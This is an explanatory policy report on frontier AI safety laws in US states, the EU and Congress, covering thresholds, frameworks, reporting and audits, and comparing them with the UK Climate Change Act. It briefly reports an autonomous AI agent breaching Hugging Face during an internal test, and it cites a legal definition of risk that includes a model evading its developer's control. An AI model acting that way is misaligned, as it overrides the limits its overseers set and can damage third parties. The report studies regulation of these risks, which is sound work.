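# Legal duties for frontier AI developers: targets, published plans, reporting, advisers and independent audit

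## The five duties and the laws that contain them

Frontier AI laws apply to the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed one since 2024, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. These laws mainly address the risk that a single model contributes to mass casualties or enormous damage. Other rules cover most of the everyday harms of AI, such as biased hiring software. In the EU, those rules are in other chapters of the same act.

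Governments want enforceable promises from a few companies whose products change within months. But the facts that would show whether a company is keeping its promises, such as test results, security arrangements and what staff do with unreleased models, are internal and mostly confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in a policy that does not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California responded by letting the companies design their own risk practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving public bodies the power to check. On this view, a first law serves partly to produce the evidence that a better law would need.

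Companies also make promises that no law requires. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, including internal and external safety auditors. A company can narrow or drop even a sincere voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and a regulator usually cannot hold the company to the original wording.

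### The duties and how they depend on each other

A legislature that wants something firmer can draw on five duties.

- A statutory target is a result or level of performance that a law requires by a stated date or on a stated condition. A conditional target takes effect when a measured event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain capability.
- A safety framework is the developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. US statutes call it a frontier AI framework.
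- Reports come in several forms. A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, and it tells the authorities about a critical safety incident within hours or days. Some laws add regular confidential reports.
- An advisory body is a standing group of experts, independent of the developers, that recommends targets and judges progress but does not itself decide.
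- An audit is an outside check. A compliance audit covers whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. An adequacy assessment covers whether the framework, if followed, would reduce risk enough.

None of these duties achieves much alone. Suppose a law sets a conditional target that once a model can break into a company's network unaided, its developer must have safeguards that stop 99% (an invented figure) of attempts to use it that way. The developer's framework must then name the test for that ability, the safeguards that will follow, and the person who can hold back a release. The transparency report gives the results. An auditor then checks the records and might find that engineers tested an early version of the model but not the one they released.

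The auditor can only make that finding because the framework specified a test. If the law had set no target, the developer could have written 60% into its framework, reached 60%, and received a clean audit. The 99% target will not stay right forever, because attackers learn and models improve. The advisory body, which has no stake in the answer, has to tell the legislature when to change it.

### What the statutes mean by their terms

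The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions, often word for word. Both define a foundation model as one that has broad training data, produces general output and can do a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

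An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need roughly 3,200 years to reach the threshold, so developers spread the work over many chips. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would reach it in about 116 days. The count includes both the original training run and later training that adjusts the finished model. Lawmakers use training compute because they can specify it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In both states, the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

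A developer learns what a model can do by running a capability evaluation, a structured test in which the model attempts tasks from an area of concern, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The developer compares the result with thresholds in its safety framework, and a model that crosses a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards. An evaluation shows only what the testers got the model to do, and a determined user with more time may get it to do more.

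Evaluation itself can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) cites press accounts that the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

The New York and Illinois statutes treat internal use separately because the transparency report falls due only when a developer deploys a model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and access mainly for evaluation does not count. A company can use a new model on its own code and research well before deploying it. Both states also require large developers to send the government summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule.

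Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
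2. carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes damage that accumulates slowly over many small incidents, however large the total. The federal bill uses nearly the same test, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

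### The laws and bills

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. The last row describes the July text of the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

| Law or bill | Status | Start dates | Target | Plan | Reports | Advisory body | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 813 | Bill of the 2025–26 session | – | No | No | No | No | Scheme for private assessors |
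| California AB 1405 | Bill of the 2025–26 session | – | No | No | No | No | Rules for auditors only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law | Registration November 2026; other duties 1 January 2027 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; plan and audit 1 January 2028 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, yearly |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | Duties on general-purpose models 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | In part: scientific panel | Outside evaluation under the Code |
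| FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committee; rewrite under way | None; three sets of rules on 180-day clocks | General standard only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, yearly, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers |

Every measure that regulates developers directly requires a plan and reports. This is partly because SB 53 came first among the states and, as Ziosi notes, inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The requirements also reflect what companies already did. The New York legislature found that publishing frameworks was an established voluntary practice among the major developers, but that not all of them disclosed enough.

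The European approach differs in form. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risk, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out how signatories can show that they comply.

Audit is newer than the other duties. The Illinois law is the only enacted US law that requires developers to hire an outside auditor, and no such audit is due before 2028. Of the two California bills, SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to assess AI developers, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

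The advisory column is nearly as empty. The EU has a scientific panel of independent experts that can alert the Commission to risks. The nearest equivalent in New York and Illinois is an annual report, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, in which the responsible agency may recommend changes to the law. These agencies will have read the incident reports, but they are not independent judges of the laws they administer.

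The New York start dates come from WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Law firms have disagreed about whether the Illinois framework duty begins in 2027 or 2028. The enrolled text, the version passed by both chambers, gives 1 January 2028 for both the framework (section 10(a)) and the first audits (section 10(d)). The 2027 date applies to section 18, which requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts before it operates in the state. Mistaking that date for the start of the whole act would give 2027 for the framework duty as well.

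Illinois's act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so that duty begins when the act takes effect, which must be by 1 January 2027 for section 18 to work. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois will not require a framework until a year later. This gap probably matters little in practice, because the same companies need a framework for California and New York anyway.

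### What happened to the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the provisions on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a copy of the official record from September, lists the referral to committee that day and no action since.

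On 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing when the House returned in November, and that the pieces of the package could be combined into one bill eligible for a floor vote in December. Neither appears to have happened by the first days of December, as accounts of the bill from late November and 1 December mention no hearing or vote. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve stricter state laws, which the July text would have displaced. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still not out.

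*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is also drafting a bill on testing, audit and disclosure, Broadband Breakfast reports. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks but calls the scope and timing of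 any law uncertain while Democrats hold Congress and a Republican holds the White House. That seems right, so in the United States these duties will rest on state law for at least 2027.

The United Kingdom has promised a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models since 2024. It still has none.

### The missing targets

No law in the table sets a fixed target for developers. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. Its July text requires each developer in the top tier to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body, to assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a standard for results, which the state laws lack. But it includes no number or date, and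 two competent assessors could disagree about how to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

In New York and Illinois, the developer sets the capability thresholds in its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to comply with them. The developer may change the thresholds later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

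## The UK Climate Change Act as a working example of statutory targets

No frontier AI law sets a fixed target, so a drafter who wants one has to borrow from another field. The UK's *Climate Change Act 2008* is the obvious source. It combines a long-term target, a published plan, yearly reports and an independent advisory body, and it has been in force for eighteen years under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments. It does not require an outside audit, although its advisory body does some of an auditor's work.

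The Act grew out of the failure of a voluntary target. Labour came to power in 1997 aiming to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20%, but by 2003 the country was off course, largely because the environment department could not get the departments responsible for transport, industry and buildings to act (Diski and Collington, 2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, commissioned their case study, *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK*, to find lessons for AI regulation.

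### How the cycle runs

Section 1 requires the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to ensure that the UK's net emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. "Net" means that forests and other removals can offset any remaining emissions. Theresa May's government raised the figure from the original 80% to 100%, usually called net zero, in 2019. A minister who wants to change the figure must normally point to significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy, take advice, and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

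A target 42 years away would have put little pressure on anyone in office in 2008. The Act therefore also requires a cap on total emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget. The minister must set each budget by 30 June of the twelfth year before it starts. The deadline for the 2038–2042 budget was in 2026, eleven and a half years before the budget begins. This gives governments time to develop policies and companies time to plan their investments.

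Each budget then goes through the same steps.

1. The Climate Change Committee, the Act's advisory body, recommends a level. In February 2025 it recommended 87% below 1990 for 2038–2042.
2. The minister proposes a budget to Parliament. The minister may depart from the advice but must publish the reasons, and both Houses have to approve the order.
3. "As soon as is reasonably practicable" afterwards, the minister publishes a plan. It must contain policies for meeting every budget up to the new one, the dates when they should take effect, and their impact on each sector of the economy.
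4. Every year the minister publishes emissions figures, and the Committee reports to Parliament on progress. The government must reply, as it did to the 2025 report in the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025).
5. Within 17 months of the end of the period, the minister publishes the final count. If emissions exceeded the budget, the minister must explain why and produce a plan to make up the excess later.

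The Act lets a minister borrow up to 1% of the next budget or carry a surplus forward, after taking the Committee's advice. Once the deadline for setting a budget has passed, the minister cannot revoke it, and can amend it only if there have been significant changes affecting the basis of the original decision.

The Committee consists largely of senior academics. Ministers in London and the devolved governments appoint them jointly, and the UK government controls the budget. The Committee can advise but has no power to decide anything. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) reports that David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, pressed in 2006 for an independent body that could adjust the targets itself. The Labour government kept that power for ministers. Most of the experts Diski and Collington interviewed agreed with this decision, and thought binding advice would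 have been undemocratic and impossible to pass into law. Ministers have ignored the Committee's advice, most visibly on diets and airport expansion.

The long cycle weakens accountability. Parliament approved the seventh budget in 2026, but the Committee will not assess the result until 2044, when the ministers who proposed it will almost certainly have left office. The Conservatives raised this problem in 2007, when they argued for annual targets to stop one government passing its failures on to the next. The yearly progress report partly addresses the problem, because the Committee uses it to judge whether the government's plans are credible, years before the emissions can be counted.

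### The record on emissions

The Climate Change Committee gives the seven budgets as follows, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (MtCO2e). This unit converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

| Budget | Period | Cap (MtCO2e) | Cut from 1990 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 26% | Met |
| Second | 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 32% | Met |
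| Third | 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 38% | Met |
| Fourth | 2023–2027 | 1,950 | 52% | Assessment in 2029 |
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | 1,725 | 58% | Assessment in 2034 |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | 965 | 78% | Assessment in 2039 |
| Seventh | 2038–2042 | 535 | 87% | Assessment in 2044 |

The sixth and seventh budgets include international aviation and shipping, which earlier budgets excluded, so the limits tighten more than the difference between the caps indicates.

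The UK met its first three carbon budgets, but these early budgets were easy to meet. One of Diski and Collington's interviewees, who helped design the Act, called them "basically pointless as they were set at such a low level of ambition". Emissions were already falling before 2008 as power companies moved from coal to gas and the economy moved from manufacturing to services. The recession after the financial crisis then reduced emissions during the first budget period, and the Covid lockdowns reduced them during the third, both independently of climate policy.

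It is hard to say how much of the fall the Act caused. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found that electricity supply accounts for almost half of the reduction since 2008. Emissions from coal power reached zero in 2025. Policy helped end coal power, since Britain taxed fossil fuels and subsidised renewables, but cheap gas had begun to displace coal long before. EU measures also contributed, producing 40% of the UK's reduction between 1990 and 2016 according to an estimate that Diski and Collington cite.

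Meeting the first three budgets is therefore weak evidence that statutory targets cut emissions. There is better evidence that the Act changed how governments and companies plan. Diski and Collington's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that the long-term targets gave businesses some certainty about where policy was going. The UK also built the world's second-largest offshore wind market after the Act passed, but the industry had price support, planning deadlines and a public investment bank as well.

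The later budgets will be harder to meet. In its June 2026 report, the Committee judged the fourth budget well on track and found credible policies for the fifth. For the sixth, only about three-fifths of the necessary cuts have plans that are credible or carry limited risk. Under the Paris Agreement, the UK has also promised to cut emissions to 68% below 1990 levels by 2030. The Committee found that, of the cuts still needed for that target, 44% have credible plans, 15% have plans with some risk, 19% have plans with significant risk, 4% have insufficient plans and 17% have no plan.

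This is an improvement on 2024, when credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed for 2030, according to the UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero*. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) warns that the government plan and the baseline have both changed since then, so the figures show that coverage has improved but not precisely by how much.

The table also shows a drawback of setting budgets so early. Parliament set the fourth and fifth budgets when the 2050 target was still an 80% cut. The fifth requires an average cut of 58% over a period that includes 2030, ten percentage points less than the UK has pledged internationally for that year. A government could meet the fifth budget and still fall well short of that pledge, so the Committee says the government must cut emissions by more than the budgets require.

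### What enforces a duty that carries no fine

The Act contains no penalty for a missed target. A fine on a minister's department would only move public money between government accounts. The Act relies instead on the duty to explain a failure, the Committee's public criticism, and the courts.

In October 2021 the government published its plan for the sixth carbon budget as part of its Net Zero Strategy. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the plan through judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. In July 2022 the High Court found the plan unlawful because the government had not published enough detail on how it would meet the target. Leventhal (2025) notes that this case, *R (Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth & Good Law Project)*, was the first in which the court considered the duties to prepare and publish policies.

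The government produced a second plan in March 2023. The same groups challenged it in court and won again in May 2024. The minister had approved the plan on the assumption that every policy would deliver in full. The court held that the evidence did not justify this assumption, so the decision was irrational. Linklaters' *UK High Court rules approval of government's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan* explains that the court also held that, if the minister had not assumed full delivery, his officials had given him too little information to judge which policies might fall short.

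Together the rulings turned a duty to publish a plan into a duty to publish one that the minister has good reason to believe will work, but they did not make the plan more ambitious. The court gave the government a year to write a new plan and later extended the deadline because of the 2024 election. The third version, published in October 2025, projects slower emissions cuts in transport and buildings than the plan it replaced, and the government admits in it that the plan falls short of the 2030 pledge. The rulings produced a more honest plan four years after the first. That delay was tolerable for a carbon budget that starts in 2033, but several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

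No court has yet had to decide what follows from a missed carbon budget, because no government has missed one. Scotland's experience suggests that a legislature may remove a target before it is missed. Scotland had its own statutory target of a 75% cut in emissions by 2030, which the Scottish Government dropped when it became unachievable.

### Whether the Act will last

The House of Commons passed the Act in 2008 with only five votes against. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. Reform UK, a party further to the right that was then leading the polls, had already promised to "ditch net-zero".

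Badenoch argues that Britain cannot reach net zero without bankrupting itself, that the Act has imposed costs on the country, and that cutting emissions has little point if others do not. Her party also claims that the Act forces governments into particular policies. Carbon Brief disputes each point. The Committee's latest estimate of the net cost is £116 billion over 25 years, or about £70 per person per year, while the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, estimates that 3C of warming could take 8% off the UK economy by the early 2070s. Sixty-nine countries now have similar framework laws, up from four in 2008. The Act leaves the choice of policies entirely to ministers.

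These replies vary in strength. The 8% loss would come from global warming, which a country with 1% of world emissions cannot prevent alone, so the comparison of costs is only valid if other countries also act. The point about policies is correct as a reading of the Act, but a government that must have a credible plan for an 87% cut has limited choices. It can choose between heat pumps and another clean way of heating homes, but it cannot keep most of the gas boilers.

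The old consensus had gone by the time Parliament voted on the seventh carbon budget. The sixth had passed in 2021 without a full Commons debate, as *Analysis* by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British think tank, points out. On 24 June 2026 the Commons approved the seventh by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records 85 Conservatives and 6 Reform MPs against and none from either party in favour. A day earlier the House of Lords had passed a motion of regret by 61 votes to 60, according to the UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), though this did not block the order. The budget still passed six days before the statutory deadline, while the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was leaving office.

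In September a Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, was due to seek permission to introduce a bill to repeal the Act. The Liberal Democrat MP Heylings writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that his party withdrew the plan the night before. She suggests the reason may have been procedural, because Bowie had just joined the shadow cabinet and such motions are for backbenchers. There is no sign that the party has changed its mind about repeal.

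Repealing the Act would require a new act, with votes in both Houses. A barrister consulted by Carbon Brief argues that repeal without similar commitments in its place would also breach the UK's treaty obligations. A determined future majority could still remove the Act, but it would have to do so in public and over some time. Policies outside the Act have had less protection. In September 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak simply announced a five-year delay to the ban on new petrol and diesel cars.

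### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Diski and Collington liken AI to climate because both run through the whole economy and in both the regulator faces powerful established companies. That describes AI in general better than it describes frontier models, which come from a handful of developers. A more useful question for drafters of frontier AI law is what made the British approach workable and whether the same conditions exist for frontier AI.

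1. **One agreed quantity.** A tonne of carbon dioxide from a cement works counts the same as a tonne from a car. This condition fails for AI. No unit adds the risk of a biological attack to the risk of a cyberattack. Training compute is countable but too rough a guide to danger to fill the gap. A legislature could still set numbers for narrower things, such as the share of attempted misuse that a safeguard stops.

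2. **A measured baseline.** Britain had emissions data going back to 1990 and an environmental regulator from 1996. One of the Act's designers told Diski and Collington that these were "building blocks without which the Climate Change Act could not have been built". This condition mostly fails for AI, because developers hold the test results and the tests keep changing. The reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois could start to build a baseline, which is a good reason to have them before any target.

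3. **Slow change.** UK emissions fell by 1.8% in 2025. Power stations and boilers last for decades, so a minister can say something sensible about 2038. This condition plainly fails for AI, where forecasts go wrong within a year or two. Even in climate policy the twelve-year lead left two budgets out of date.

4. **Known ways to reduce the harm.** In 2008 governments already knew that they could replace coal with gas, wind or nuclear power, and roughly what it would cost. This condition holds in part for AI. Developers know how to restrict access, secure a model against theft and monitor its use, but they cannot say with much confidence how much catastrophic risk each measure removes. Climate policy is moving in the same direction. The government's plan relies on machinery that removes carbon dioxide from the air or from exhaust gases for 17% of the cuts between 2031 and 2037, and the Committee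 says it lacks detail on how this will happen.

5. **A duty on the government.** Every target in the Act binds a minister. This condition fails for AI, because the AI laws bind companies.

The last difference matters most because the Act's enforcement depends on it. A minister answers to Parliament and voters, and a court can strike down a minister's decision as irrational, whereas a chief executive answers mainly to shareholders, and judicial review does not normally reach a private company's decisions. Suppose a developer's safety framework assumed that every safeguard would work perfectly, much the same assumption for which the British minister lost in court. The developer would probably not break the New York or Illinois law as long as it published the framework and followed it. A target for companies therefore needs a regulator and penalties from the start.

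In one respect, targets suit companies better than governments, because a company has more direct control over the result. A minister has to answer for emissions from millions of cars and boilers that other people own, and can only influence them through taxes, subsidies and rules. A frontier developer decides for itself what to train, whom to give access and when to release, so it has fewer people to blame if it misses a target.

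British climate policy binds companies too, but through separate rules. Carmakers must sell a rising share of electric vehicles each year, and large polluters must keep within their emissions allowances or buy more. Ministers can change these rules much faster than the 2050 target, and face constant pressure to weaken them. In its 2026 report, the Committee urged the government not to weaken the electric vehicle rule, amid press reports of a reversal.

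An AI law could use the same two layers. It could give a minister a lasting duty to keep catastrophic risk from frontier models low and to publish a plan for doing so, while regulations set targets for companies and are updated as the models change. The American state laws put duties only on companies, set no targets, and make no official responsible for the level of risk that remains.

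## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Most frontier AI laws use two tests to set out which companies they bind. The first identifies frontier models by the compute used to train them, and the second uses the developer's size, measured in money, to determine which developers of those models have the heavier duties.

| Law or bill | Model test | Size test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
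| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
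| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations | None |

The revenue test for the lower federal tier is easy to meet, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. Whether a developer falls in this tier depends mostly on the $1 billion spending test.

### What each test measures and misses

Regulators like training compute because it is easy to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the standard argument that a developer can calculate the figure from the model's design or its hardware records, and cannot reduce it without getting a weaker model if the algorithms stay the same. Because compute is a rough guide to danger, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter for closer scrutiny, and advises against using it to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

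One gap in the filter is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the compute that went into the larger model, so a developer could use 10^25 operations to distil a frontier model into a smaller one that would need no transparency report.

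Compute used after pre-training is another difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how early rules relied on the compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, just before two other uses of compute grew in importance. These were reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and answering prompts. The US definitions count compute used for reinforcement learning but not for answering.

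A heavily post-trained model can also use less training compute than an older, weaker one. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1% of that used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone could add a dangerous skill to an open model just under the threshold without pushing it over.

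Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply and roughly how many people use their products, but a revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still not count as very large under the FRONTIER Act. It would not count as large either, because that tier also requires revenue, so it would have only the basic duties of any frontier developer.

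A laboratory inside a bigger group is easier to deal with, because the law can add up the group's revenue. California does this, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The July text of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is meant to do the same but defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a laboratory its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company could exploit it.

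A spending test can cover a laboratory that has no product, but fixed dollar amounts quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would have taken more than two years to spend $1 billion at the 2023 rate, but would take about nine days at the 2026 rate. The comparison is rough because these figures may include the cost of serving customers, which the bill does not list as development spending.

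### How a compute threshold decays

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, because algorithms and training data improve. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls the resulting problem "compute threshold decay". If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that first needed C operations needs C / r^t after t years.

Suppose a model first becomes able to break into company networks unaided at 10^26 operations. The table shows how much compute a later developer would need for the same ability.

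| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | Time to reach the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 year 3 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Nobody knows which row is right, and estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3 to 4 times, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times for 2023–2025. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch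 AI article on software progress, found published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The spread comes largely from scarce data. A common method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the slope. Developers often keep their compute figures private and benchmarks soon become too easy, so each slope is based on only a handful of models. Ho mentions one slope of 30,000 times a year. He also reports a criticism of his own earlier paper, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Without that assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

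*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower decay. It found that the efficiency advantage of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, over the older LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains depend this much on scale, a small developer gets less out of the same methods than a large one. But these experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, one hundred-millionth of the legal threshold.

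The relevant rate for a coverage rule is how fast a follower can reach a capability level that someone else has already reached, by any means including distillation. MIRI tried to measure this rate, though with noisy data, while the older estimate of 3 times a year mostly reflects pre-training. A drafter should probably plan for a rate nearer 10 times a year, which would make the 10^26 threshold out of date within a year or two.

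A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time, because training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Mondaq counted only a handful of models above 10^26 operations in July 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be unremarkable by 2030 standards.

The threshold should rise if the aim is to regulate only the few most advanced developers, and fall if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. The statutes define catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, which points towards lowering the threshold. But an old capability may become less dangerous as defences improve. That is plausible for software flaws, which companies can patch, but much less so for biological weapons.

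### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Any change requires public consultation and takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

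The bill's sponsors want to keep the law narrow. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said it focuses on "only … the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product at all. A threshold that can only rise has two benefits. It gives smaller firms certainty, because a company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows that no official can bring it under the law partway through the run. It also leaves any extension of the law to Congress.

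The size tests already exempt small firms from audits. A lower compute threshold would give them only the bottom tier's duties, mainly a report on each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents. These duties are modest for a company whose model might help someone make a weapon.

The clause also conflicts with the criteria for setting thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. An Under Secretary who found dangerous models at 10^25 operations could publish the finding but not act on it.

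Congress could itself lower the compute threshold, but it has not yet passed the bill. King, who otherwise strongly supports the bill, wants the Under Secretary to be able to move the threshold in either direction. None of the changes that Lau and colleagues report in Trahan's rewrite affects the threshold clause. The Under Secretary would also need staff who can judge the evidence, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers.

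The power to lower the threshold would help for a limited time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulating by compute will probably become unworkable if training keeps getting more efficient, for example once someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Long before then, a threshold low enough to catch dangerous models would also cover thousands of harmless ones, and the law would need another way to tell the two apart.

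### Other ways to draw the line

Capability tests measure what models can do, which is what the law is concerned with. King suggests that a model should also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. A distilled model that did so would be covered however little compute it used. For audits, Brundage and colleagues use a relative standard, which covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This standard rises as the best systems improve, but it would not cover a specialised biology model that does badly on general tests.

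If a law uses capability tests to decide which models it covers, someone, usually the developer, has to run them before anyone knows whether the law applies. A company that wanted to avoid being covered could test an unfinished version or make little effort to bring out the model's full abilities. Compute is much harder to understate, because chip purchases, electricity use and cloud contracts leave records.

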